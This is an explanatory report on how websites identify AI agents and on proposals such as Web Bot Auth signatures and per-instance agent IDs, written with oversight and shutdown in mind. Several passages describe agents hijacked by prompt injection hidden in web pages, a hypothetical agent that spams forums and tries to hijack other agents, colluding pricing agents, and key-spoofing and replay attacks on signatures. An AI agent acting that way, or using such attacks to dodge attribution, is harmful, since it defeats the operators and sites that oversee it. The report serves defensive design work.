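# Identifying and authenticating AI agents on the web: the standards work and what it can do for oversight

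## What a website can know about the software calling it

AI agents are programs, built on AI models, that act towards a goal someone has given them. Many work on websites, where they search, fill in forms, log in to accounts and buy things for a user, who may be a person or an organisation. Websites have no dependable way to recognise an agent or learn who runs it. Engineers at internet companies, payment networks and standards bodies are now writing rules that would let an agent prove who is behind it. Much of this work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers.

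Businesses have begun restricting AI agents without waiting for the rules. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would bar unauthorised personal agents from its site and app and from bookings through travel agencies. It cited exposed passwords, unintended purchases and the legal requirement that a human confirm at check-in that bags hold no explosives. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bank of America had warned customers the week before never to share logins with agents, and that banks and airlines find it increasingly hard to distinguish customers from their AI assistants. To enforce its ban, United must be able to detect when an agent is being used.

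### A flight booking, seen from the airline's server

Suppose a traveller, Ruth, asks an agent to book her a flight from Denver to Boston on Friday morning for at most $400. The agent is hosted, which means it runs on the computers of its operator, the company that offers it, and it uses an ordinary web browser there. The operator starts a fresh copy of the software, called an instance, for Ruth's task. The instance opens the airline's site, searches for flights, enters Ruth's details and pays with her card. Current agents can do this. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on a mock flight-booking site with date pickers, drop-down menus and a multi-step form. All seven completed the booking, though one sometimes took ten minutes.

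The airline's server receives none of this background, only a series of HTTP requests, the messages any browser sends to ask for a page or submit a form. Web clients are "unauthenticated by default", according to *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The server has only a few clues about the client, chiefly an IP address, a User-Agent header and perhaps a login.

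The IP address, the numeric address to which the reply goes, identifies a network. Everyone in an office may share one address, as may all the customers of a service that relays traffic, so sites have to guess how many people are using it. Cloudflare describes a site that allows ten requests a second per client and raises the limit to a hundred for an address it believes many people share. An operator can help by publishing the ranges its servers use. OpenAI does so for some products, but warns in *IP egress ranges* that a match identifies its network, "not a specific user or workspace". The ranges also change, and a site that does not keep fetching the new list will turn away real traffic.

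The User-Agent header is an unverified line of text in which the client describes itself. A program can copy the line that Chrome or Google's crawler sends. In slides for an IETF meeting, the BBC complained that the header is easy to spoof and that identifying bots takes a lot of manual work. Some operators do use the header honestly. Google, for example, puts the name "Google-Agent" in the header of agents hosted on its infrastructure and publishes their IP ranges, so a site can check whether a request with that name comes from one of those addresses.

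For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) sent OpenAI's hosted ChatGPT agent to a page that logged every header. The User-Agent line was the one for Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. Only a cryptographic signature, with a header pointing to chatgpt.com, connected the visit to OpenAI. Practice was also mixed across the industry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Developers of seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP ranges. Six agents used Chrome-like strings and home or local connections, which makes their traffic look like a person's.

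A login is much better evidence, but it identifies Ruth's account rather than the person or software using it. If Ruth gave the agent her password and it buys a ticket, the airline's records will show Ruth as the buyer.

### Agents in the cloud and agents in the user's browser

Ruth might instead have used an agent inside the browser on her own laptop. In *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a Travel Weekly reporter tried this with Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent. The reporter was already logged in to Southwest's site. The agent picked the fare, filled in the passenger's details, paused for confirmation and paid with the card stored in the account. In such a case, the airline can go only by the connection, the login and the card, which all belong to the customer.

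The User-Agent header does not help either. Willison noted that the one OpenAI's Atlas browser sent in 2025 was identical to Chrome's. Wang and colleagues conclude that a site cannot tell such agents from humans by IP address and User-Agent. That leaves fingerprinting, which means inferring what the visitor is from details of the browser and the rhythm of the visitor's typing and scrolling.

Where the agent runs also affects who can vouch for it and who can stop it. A company that hosts agents can keep a secret key on its own servers and sign what they send. Software on Ruth's laptop would have to either store the key there, where a determined owner could extract and copy it, or ask the company's servers to sign each request. The company can shut down an agent it hosts. If the agent runs on the laptop, Ruth can close the window, and the company can cut off access to the AI model if the model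 runs on its servers. If the model runs on the laptop too, the company may have no way to stop the agent.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most proposals for agent identity use key pairs, which consist of a private key that the owner keeps secret and a mathematically linked public key that the owner publishes. To sign a message, the owner computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key.

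Signature schemes usually work on a hash of the message, a short value of fixed length computed from data of any length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same hash. Hashes also serve as short names for long keys, and someone who publishes the hash of a log today can show next year that nobody has altered the log since.

A valid signature alone shows only that someone holding the private key signed exactly these bytes. Whether the airline can conclude that this was Ruth's operator depends on how it got the public key. The signature alone also doesn't show that the message is new, so an eavesdropper could capture a signed request and send it again, which is called a replay. Hoyland and Hendrickson (2025), in *Web Bot Auth use Cases*, therefore call for signing the name of the destination site, a timestamp or a nonce (a value used only once) along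 with the request. The request that Willison logged had all of these. Its signature expired after an hour and covered the site's name, the type of request, the page's path and the pointer to chatgpt.com, but no field that named a user.

Websites have long had to prove who they are. When the agent connects to the airline, the airline's server presents a TLS certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to the airline's domain name. The agent's browser checks the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection. The agent can then be confident that it has reached the right site, but the site receives no comparable information about the agent. In a variant called mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate too. Hoyland and Hendrickson see two difficulties with this. Browsers often respond to a site's request for a certificate with a dialog that confuses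 people, and issuing and revoking certificates for many clients is complicated.

A bearer token is a string that gives access to whoever presents it. The cookie that keeps Ruth logged in is a bearer token. The access tokens in OAuth, the standard that people use to let one service access their account at another, are usually bearer tokens too. A thief who copies a bearer token can do whatever it allows until it expires or its issuer revokes it, whereas a thief who copies a signed request can at most repeat that request.

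### How a proposal becomes a standard

The airline can use signatures only if it and the operator agree on which bytes to sign and where to find the public key. Anyone can propose such rules to the IETF by submitting an Internet-Draft. A draft lapses after six months unless updated, and carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". If enough people want to pursue a subject, the IETF charters a working group. *Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025) describes the early steps of one such effort. A side meeting in Bangkok drew a crowd, discussion moved to a mailing list, and Nottingham then requested a formal session to propose a group. A working group adopts drafts and revises them until it reaches rough consensus. The whole IETF may then comment, and if a steering group (the IESG) approves the draft, it is published as a numbered RFC. Some RFCs are informational or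 experimental rather than standards.

The IETF standardized the general format for signing HTTP messages as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Web Bot Auth, the set of rules for using that format to identify bots and agents, has its own working group. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers agents that act for end users but expressly excludes authenticating those users.

The status of a W3C document depends on which kind of group wrote it. A working group has a charter that the W3C's member organisations have reviewed, its participants make patent commitments, and its drafts can become W3C Recommendations, the consortium's term for finished standards. A community group needs only a few supporters to start, and anyone can join. Its reports are not standards and can become standards only if a working group takes them up.

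Specifications that aren't standards can still matter. The header that revealed Linux in Willison's log comes from WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*. Chrome sends it even though this community group document carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one.

### Which identity, and permission to do what

Authentication means checking that a party is who or what it says it is. Authorization means deciding, or proving, what a party may do. Delegation means giving another party the authority to act on one's behalf within limits. In the booking, the airline authenticates the operator if it verifies the operator's signature, and it authorizes the agent when it lets the agent buy a ticket. Ruth delegated authority to the agent when she told it to spend up to $400. The airline can't learn that limit from the operator's signature, even if the signature is valid.

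Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can also establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST propose to study identification, authorization, delegation and logging as separate problems. Their project would start with agents inside a company's own systems and set aside external agents from untrusted sources, which is what Ruth's agent is to the airline.

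"Agent identity" is itself ambiguous, because the phrase can name any of four things.

| Identity of the | In the booking | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company whose servers run the agent | Which product, which running copy, for whom |
| Software | The product, perhaps with a version number | Who is running it, which copy, for whom |
| Instance | The one copy started for Ruth's task | Who runs it and who asked, unless someone keeps a record |
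| User | Ruth | Whether a program is acting for her, and which one |

OpenAI's signatures illustrate the first row. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a website can use them to verify that a request comes from ChatGPT. The website can then be certain of the operator, but the name given to the software varies between lists. The product making the request is a hosted browser, and the security company Akamai lists its traffic as "ChatGPT Agent", while Cloudflare lists it as "dots, OpenAI" in one menu and "ChatGPT Operator" in another. Knowing the operator also doesn't tell the website who chose the action. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does.

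A website can also know which software is calling it without knowing who operates it. Two of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source, so anyone may run a copy. Flanagan points out that instances complicate this further, because an agent may create a subagent for part of its task, and it is unclear how much a website dealing with the subagent needs to know about the rest.

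Supplying all four identities every time would disclose too much. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent is looking for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain price, and arrives in time for a job interview that the person's current employer must not find out about. The airline needs very little of this information. If the agent used the same identifier on every site, others could piece the details together.

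### Oversight, accountability and shutdown

People want agents to be identifiable for different purposes, and three of them bear on whether humans can keep control of deployed agents.

Overseeing agents requires knowing that a visitor is an agent, connecting the actions of one instance, and having someone examine a record of those actions. The airline sees only what happens on its own site, and Ruth sees what the operator chooses to show her. The operator can see nearly everything a hosted instance does, so an outsider such as a regulator would find most of the useful evidence in the operator's logs. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and that ten of the 30 gave users detailed traces of their actions.

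Accountability means finding who is responsible for what an agent did. Suppose the agent pays $640 for the ticket. Ruth may blame the operator, who may reply that she approved the price. Settling the dispute requires evidence of the limit Ruth set and a reliable link from the purchase to the instance, and from the instance to both Ruth and the operator. It also requires a legal person whom someone can contact or sue. A public key or domain name is enough to check a signature, but neither is a legal person who can be held liable for a refund.

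To shut down an agent, someone must know which instance is causing the trouble, who controls it and how to reach them quickly, and the person reached must have a working way to stop it. Staufer and colleagues, who worked from public documents and did not test the controls, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

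These controls belong to users and operators. The airline can refuse the agent's requests, and if the operator's key has leaked, the operator can revoke it so that signatures made with it fail verification. Neither step stops the program from running, and it can move to another airline's site or return with unsigned requests.

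## The proposal to give every running AI system an ID

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various co-authors have proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own ID, so that outsiders such as the airline can get a harmful agent stopped. Anyone harmed by an instance could report its ID to the operator, who could then stop that instance without stopping other customers' agents.

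In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that societies need better information about who uses agents, where, how and why. They consider three ways to get it: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Operators, which they call deployers, would carry out most of these measures. In one example, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams. The regulator uses the identifier attached to the agent's transactions to find its "agent card", a record about the agent, then asks the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

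### What an ID would contain and who would see it

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define an ID as a container for an identifier (a unique string) and attributes, which can be any information about the agent. Their basic format combines a system identifier, shared by every copy of a product, with an instance identifier that belongs to one copy. They tentatively suggest that operators include or link to a system card (a document describing the system), a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

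Under the proposal, an instance corresponds to one user and one history of interaction, which is roughly a chat session. If the user reopens a saved session, it keeps its ID. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, there are two instances, each with its own ID and a link to the original.

The argument for giving each instance an ID is that copies of one product can behave very differently. Users give them different instructions, and any copy may malfunction or be hijacked by prompt injection, for example through text hidden on a web page. If Ruth's booking agent is hijacked and the airline knows only which product it is, the airline must block all of that product's users or none. The signatures that agents send today mostly don't solve this problem, because they identify an operator rather than an instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and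 colleagues, 2025) compares an instance's ID to the process ID that lets an operating system monitor or restrict one running program.

Only some of what an agent does would need an ID. In the *Visibility* paper, Chan and colleagues single out significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. The ID could go in a header when the agent contacts a website, and in a watermark when it produces an image, though users can often remove watermarks. Ruth's agent might therefore attach its ID to the payment but not to the flight search.

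The website, the user and any other agent in the exchange would receive the ID directly. Auditors and regulators could obtain it later from records. These parties need not all see the same attributes. For instance, the user's identity might be visible only to government authorities, and Chan and colleagues would attach it only where the stakes are high. They concede that it is hard to stop recipients from passing such information on. The 2025 paper offers an alternative in which a trusted intermediary holds the user's legal identity and discloses it when someone has good reason to ask, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

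The proposal works only if the reader can check the ID. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the website or forge one in an operator's name. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and the operator's signature guards against forgery. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to a different instance, and guarding against that requires a link between the ID and the particular output it came with. Chan and colleagues cite C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to media files, but only as an illustration of how this might be done.

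### An agent that disrupts several services

The *IDs* paper contains a scenario about shutdown, which Chan and colleagues credit to Zittrain. A user runs an agent that continually recommends things to watch and buy. The agent contacts search engines, discussion forums and other services, and gives each its ID. Without the user's knowledge, it malfunctions and starts spamming the forums, overloading some services with requests and trying to hijack other agents. The services block it and use the information in the ID to notify the operator. After receiving several complaints about the same ID, the operator investigates, and may shut the agent down and tell the user.

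A forum could also act without IDs by blocking the agent's IP address or canceling its API token, the string that gives a program access to the forum's software interface. These measures work immediately and need no one else's cooperation, but they protect only that forum.

| Measure | Where it takes effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Block the IP address | One service | The address may change, and other people may share it |
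| Cancel the API token | One service | The agent can still use every other service |
| Block the ID | One service, unless services share reports | The agent can leave the ID out where nobody requires it |
| Report the ID to the operator | Everywhere, if the operator stops the instance | The operator may not respond |

Blocking an ID at one forum achieves little more than cancelling a token there. Most of the benefit comes from reporting the ID to the agent's operator, who could then stop the agent everywhere. A shared ID would also show a forum and a shop that they were dealing with the same agent. Tokens could not show this, even if the two shared records, because each service issues its own. Services might instead alert the user, but Chan and colleagues note that a careless user, or one with many agents running in the background, may not notice. They present IDs as a backup for such cases.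 They also say it is unclear how much damage disruption by such agents would do, and that operators might ignore the complaints.

A second scenario involves crime and shows a smaller benefit. A user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different operators, and has each make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. Police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that police might identify the user anyway by tracing IP addresses through internet providers, in which case the IDs would only save time.

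### From noticing the harm to stopping the instance

In the malfunction scenario, someone must notice the harm, identify the instance, reach the party responsible for it, and get the instance shut down. If each step had, say, a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The 90% figure is invented for illustration. A reliable ID alone may not make shutdown reliable, because the other steps can still fail.

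Spam is easy to notice, but harm that builds up slowly or across many cases is much harder to spot. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that recruits staff for a company over a long period, whose bias might become visible only in the overall pattern of hiring. Other harms require several agents, as when pricing agents collude and each one's behaviour looks ordinary by itself. An ID cannot detect these harms in the first place. It can help an operator connect complaints that would each look trivial alone, but only if the services recorded the ID alongside the action.

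Investigators can identify the instance responsible only if they can assume that the harm came from one instance and that it presented its own ID. The operator cannot always see where an instance begins and ends. For example, a user might combine two hosted instances into a larger system on a home computer, and the operator would see only the two parts. Links between a parent agent and its sub-agents help, but a user can avoid them by manually copying the contents of an old session into a new one. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run many copies at once, so nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes harms that emerge from many individually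 reasonable actions, which investigators can attribute only to the whole group of agents.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will need more than "thin" identity, which ties AIs' actions to people. It will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They reason that agents make many decisions no human reviews, so the law must sometimes deter the agent itself, and penalizing the wrong AI deters nothing. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate on every action it takes. This is a serious objection to using IDs to punish or deter agents, but a weaker one to using them for shutdown, because an operator can terminate a running program without settling whether it and its copies count as one agent.

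To be reachable, an agent's operator needs staff who read complaints and act on them quickly, since an agent can do a great deal before any human notices. Even when the operator is known, it may be unclear who has to pay for the damage. Chan and colleagues address this in the 2025 paper with what they call identity binding, in which someone verifies a person's or company's legal identity and links it to the agent or its actions. Reid and colleagues explain that the link can break even inside one organisation, because several people may share the account an agent uses, or an agent may serve many people while nobody records whose task it was doing. They recommend linking every agent ID to a named, accountable owner.

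Finally, the operator must have a control that can stop the right instance, and Staufer and colleagues found none documented on some business platforms. Sub-agents may also keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them. Reid and colleagues propose passing the shutdown signal down to sub-agents, and limiting their number and lifespan in case the signal doesn't reach them. Even after a complete shutdown, the user can start a new instance with the same instructions and a new ID, and if a malicious web page caused the trouble, the page may cause it again.

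If people run agents on their own machines, the user may be the only operator to contact. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments on the computers they rent out, but this would not detect a single agent running on a laptop.

### Theft, targeting and the incentive to take part

One of the risks Chan and his co-authors discuss is that an attacker's agent could pass under someone else's ID. An innocent user may then face accusations and lack the expertise to show that the system was at fault. They say that everyone who can see an ID should learn when it has been compromised, and that investigators should not treat IDs as conclusive. Both recommendations are sensible, but the second limits how far a service or operator that has to act within minutes can safely rely on an ID.

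IDs could also make agents and their users easier to target. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers pick valuable victims and plant hostile instructions on websites those agents often visit. The earlier *IDs* paper raises similar worries about advertisers and political campaigns, and about governments that might force operators to reveal users. Showing each reader of an ID only the information it needs would reduce these risks but not remove them, because websites could still recognise the ID from one visit to the next. The 2025 paper leaves open how to limit such abuse.

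Users and operators may also have little reason to present an ID. Chan and colleagues answer that others can supply the incentive. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs before large transactions, and services could slow down agents without them. They compare this with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. In 2024 they also expected services to offer agents special software interfaces that required IDs, which would have been attractive because agents were then bad at using ordinary web pages. That incentive has weakened, since the agents that Wang and colleagues tested could manage with ordinary pages. The 2025 paper anticipated this and warned that any effort to steer agents towards separate channels might be time-sensitive.

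Strict requirements could also shut out people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues imagine an automated service, modelled on Let's Encrypt, that would issue IDs to these people. Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites, but it checks only that the applicant controls a domain name. A comparable service for agents would not by itself give anyone a person to contact or a way to stop the agent.

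Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation", mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they would still let agents without IDs use services. This protects users, but it also lets a scammer leave out the ID. Their proposal is therefore more convincing for accidents where the operator cooperates, as in the malfunction scenario, than for deliberate misuse. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the papers report no trial of the scheme.

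### Later assessments

In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reviewed the idea in the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, which had an advisory panel from 30 countries. They discussed identifiers for instances together with verifiable digital identities and systems for recording what users permit. They judged it too early to say whether any of these would be effective or practical at scale, and named cost, integration with existing systems, and resistance to tampering and circumvention as problems still to solve.

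By July 2026 there was more agreement on the goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, lists agent IDs among its research priorities. It finds the most convergence on using credentials to attribute actions to agents. Compliance is uneven, and some popular agents ignore even robots.txt, the file in which a website tells bots where they may go. Tools for detecting and remedying harm are less mature than tools for identifying the instance involved.

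The same document describes a practical problem with long-lasting IDs. Systems increasingly create agents for one small task and delete them soon after, so credentials may have to be equally short-lived. An agent that exists for two minutes builds up no useful history of incidents, and by the time a complaint arrives there may be no agent left to stop. Its ID could still lead investigators to the parent agent or the user if someone kept the records.

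Reid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, recommend giving each instance of an agent its own ID, even when instances are otherwise identical, rather than identifying only models or types of agent. The recommendation is meant for organisations that control all the agents involved and can impose it. They note that no central party on the open internet has the authority to make everyone issue IDs or to enforce a shutdown. China may try to supply part of that authority. According to Bengio and colleagues, its internet regulator has called for a central platform for registering agents, and a national standards committee is drafting rules for identifying both agent software and its individual instances.

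## Web Bot Auth: signing each request to a website

Web Bot Auth, the protocol behind the signature in Willison's log, already runs on live websites, while the instance IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed are still mostly unimplemented. It identifies a web address where someone publishes keys, which is coarser than identifying an instance. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), an Internet-Draft by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, sets out the current rules. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, and has not yet replaced that version.

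Meunier and Major want a website to be able to tell that it is dealing with the same party as last time and, optionally, to tie that party to something it already recognises, such as a domain name. This has to work when the agent and the website have had no earlier contact, so the operator cannot give each site a shared password in advance. Little should change for the people who run the site. Today they search their logs for an IP address or a User-Agent, and with Web Bot Auth they would search for a name they can check.

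### Building a signed request

RFC 9421, the general standard for signing HTTP messages, defines how to turn chosen parts of a request into text that sender and receiver can both reproduce exactly. It also defines two headers that carry the result. It leaves open which parts to sign and where the receiver should find the public key, and Web Bot Auth specifies both.

Suppose Ruth's agent is loading the airline's flight search, and the agent's operator owns operator.example. The software first picks which parts of the request to sign, known in the standard as components. Names that begin with @ refer to parts that are not headers. For example, @authority is the site's host name, @method is the type of request (such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form), and @path is the page's path. Web Bot Auth requires either @authority or @target-uri, which is the full address. It also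 requires the Signature-Agent header, which points to the operator's keys.

The software then writes out the signature base. This text has one line for each component and a last line with the list of components and the conditions of the signature. In the smallest form that the draft allows, it looks like this (the long last line is wrapped here):

```
"@authority": airline.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://operator.example"
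"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1796137200;expires=1796137260
    ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The software signs this text with the operator's private key. The signature base itself stays behind. The agent sends its ordinary request with three extra headers, from which the airline can rebuild the same text:

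```
GET /flights?from=DEN&to=BOS HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1796137200;expires=1796137260
    ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k7Vb2x...Qw==:
```

The addresses, times and shortened signature are invented. The keyid belongs to a public test key, which no real operator should use.

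| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sig1 | A label that ties the three headers together, since one request may carry several signatures |
| The list in parentheses | The components that the signature covers, in order |
| created | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 15:00 UTC on December 1, 2026) |
| expires | When the signature stops being valid (here one minute later) |
| keyid | A hash of the public key, which shows the site which key to use for the check |
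| tag | The fixed text "web-bot-auth", so that a site can ignore signatures made for other purposes |

All four named parameters are required. The agent may also add a nonce and sign further headers, such as one describing what the agent intends to do on the site.

### Checking the signature

When the request arrives, the airline's server works through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If it cannot parse them, it may return an error.
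2. It may discard any signature whose tag is not "web-bot-auth".
3. It looks in its cache for a key that matches the keyid and that came from the address in Signature-Agent.
4. If it has no such key, it fetches the operator's key directory.
5. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it actually received, then uses the public key to check the signature against that text. It also checks that the signature has not expired.

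The key directory is a short file at a fixed path on the operator's domain, in this case `https://operator.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. For the request above, the server's reply might include the following:

```
Cache-Control: max-age=86400

{"keys": [{"kid": "poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
           "use": "sig", "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
           "x": "JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs"}]}
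```

The value after "x" is the public key, "crv" gives the type of key, and "kid" repeats the hash from the request. The first line lets the airline keep its copy for 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours, so it doesn't need to fetch the directory again for most requests. A directory entry can also give the dates when a key becomes valid and when it expires.

Fetching the directory is risky because the visitor chooses the address. A malicious visitor could point the airline's server at a machine inside the airline's private network, or at an enormous file. Meunier and Major therefore advise sites to limit the size and duration of each fetch and to refuse private addresses. Sites also must not follow redirects.

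The check can find a request verified, invalid or unverified. A request is invalid if, for example, the signature doesn't match. It is unverified if the site lacks the information to decide, perhaps because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major suggest treating an unverified request as one clue among others, since a site can't judge the sender from an outage. One operator's outage could produce many unverified requests at once, on every site whose copy of the directory expires during it.

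The airline can do all this itself or leave it to a company that relays traffic to its site, such as Cloudflare. The signature is part of the HTTP message rather than the encrypted connection, so it can pass through the company's servers intact. But if those servers change a part of the message that the agent signed, the airline can no longer check the signature. In that case, the company can check it and pass on the result, which the airline has to trust.

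### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the airline can conclude that someone with a key published at operator.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major warn that a valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request.

The first of these limits exists because the airline has checked a domain name, which doesn't by itself identify a company. If the domain is chatgpt.com, the airline can connect it to OpenAI because it already knows who owns it. If a stranger registered the domain yesterday, the signature will be just as valid, but the airline won't know who is behind it. Someone has to link domains to companies, which is one reason lists of approved agents have grown up around the protocol.

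A scammer can sign requests as easily as anyone else, so a signature is not evidence of good intentions. The draft also does not define a way to show what Ruth authorized or delegated.

An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again under another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, and say that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. For oversight, the protocol is therefore most useful in the same cases as the instance ID, when something has gone wrong and the operator wants to help. In Chan and colleagues' example of an agent that spams forums, a forum could use the signature to work out which domain to complain to. The signature would not identify the instance responsible, so the forum would have to give the operator the time and content of the requests and hope that the operator's logs were good enough to find it.

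Meunier and Major recommend that an operator give two agents separate keys and directories if it wants sites to tell them apart. The operator could also put an instance ID in an extra header and sign it, but the draft defines no such header, so sites would have no common way to read the ID.

### Why the identifier is a URL

A public key alone makes a poor name for an agent, because keys have to change from time to time and the hash in keyid changes with them. A site that identified an agent only by its key would treat it as a new agent after every key change and could not connect it to its record under the old key.

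Meunier and Major therefore use the URL where the site fetched the key as the identifier. To change keys, the operator publishes the new key next to the old one, moves its agents over, and then removes the old one. The URL stays the same, so sites that recognised the agent before still recognise it. The key's hash is the identifier only when the site has no URL it can rely on, and a new key then means a new identity.

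A URL that arrives in a header is only a claim, since the sender can write anything there. It becomes an identifier once the site has found, at that URL, a key that verifies the request. Sites must therefore store each key together with the URL it came from and look up the pair. The following attack shows what can happen if a site looks up the key alone:

1. An attacker publishes a key at attacker.example and sends the airline an ordinary signed request. The airline fetches the key and stores it under its keyid.
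2. The attacker sends a second request, signed with the same key, but writes operator.example in the Signature-Agent header.
3. The airline finds the keyid in its cache. The signature is valid, because the attacker really did sign this request with that key.
4. The airline records the request as coming from operator.example.

The real operator could neither notice nor stop this. The airline never fetches the operator's directory, so changing or removing keys there would make no difference. If the airline looks up the pair instead, it finds no such key for operator.example, fetches the real directory, and discovers that the key isn't in it.

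The opposite trick is to copy someone else's key. Jonathan Hoyland warned at a meeting in Montréal that anyone can host anyone's public key at their own URL, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). The copier still cannot sign anything without the private key. The September 2026 draft also requires every signature to cover its own Signature-Agent entry, so nobody can relabel a request signed for operator.example as one from attacker.example. Meunier and Major add a safeguard for sites that get keys from a list someone else compiled. The directory's server can sign its reply, along with its domain name, using each key it lists, to show that the key's holder took part. If a key on such a list lacks this proof, the site may use it to check signatures but must not attribute the requests to any URL.

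How well a URL identifies its owner depends on its form. By default, Signature-Agent contains only a domain, and the site looks for the directory at the reserved path, which whoever runs the domain controls. An operator may instead give the full address of a key file, or of a metadata document of the kind OAuth clients publish. The encrypted connection proves which host served that file, but not who controls its path. For example, on a platform where customers upload their own pages, a customer could publish keys under the platform's domain name. A site can still count or block requests by such a URL, but it needs the default form to match an agent against a name in robots.txt.

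### Replaying a captured request

The example request meets every requirement in the draft but has a serious weakness. Its signature covers the airline's name and the pointer to the operator's keys, but not the type of request, the page or the content. Until the signature expires, anyone who copies the three headers can attach them to any other request to the same airline.

Encryption hides these headers from outsiders on the network, but the companies that relay the traffic can see them, and the headers may end up in log files. Suppose Ruth's agent signs this way and sets its signatures to expire after 24 hours, the longest period that Meunier and Major recommend. If a contractor with access to a log copies the headers and uses them to flood the airline's login page, the airline will blame operator.example for the flood. The contractor can't get into Ruth's account without her session cookie,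 but does get any special treatment the airline gives the operator, such as a higher request limit.

An agent can sign more of the request to narrow what a copy is good for:

| The signature covers the host name and | Until it expires, a copy works for |
|---|---|
| Nothing else about the request | Any type of request to any page, with any content |
| @method and @path | The same type of request to the same page, with any search terms or form content |
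| @method and @target-uri | The same type of request to the same full address, with any form content |
| @method, @target-uri and a hash of the content | An exact repeat |

ChatGPT agent signs more than the minimum, since the signature Willison logged covered the type of request and the path. Signing the full address is riskier because a server along the way may reorder the search terms, which would invalidate the signature. Meunier and Major offer a way to sign individual search terms instead.

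Web Bot Auth does not require a hash of the content. The stated reasons are that most automated traffic only fetches pages, and that an agent would have to hold each upload in memory to compute the hash before sending it. This is sensible for a search engine's crawler, but a booking agent submits forms whose content includes the passenger's name, the flight and the payment details. An operator whose agents buy things has good reason to include the hash anyway.

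Even an exact repeat can do harm if the request places an order. Only a check for repeats prevents this, usually by means of a nonce. The site records each nonce and refuses any request that reuses one. On a large site, many servers have to share that record and update it without delay, and Meunier and Major leave it to each site to decide whether this is worth the trouble. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and for that reason suggests that signatures expire after about a minute. A program can send thousands of copies in a minute, so the short expiry limits the damage but does not prevent it.

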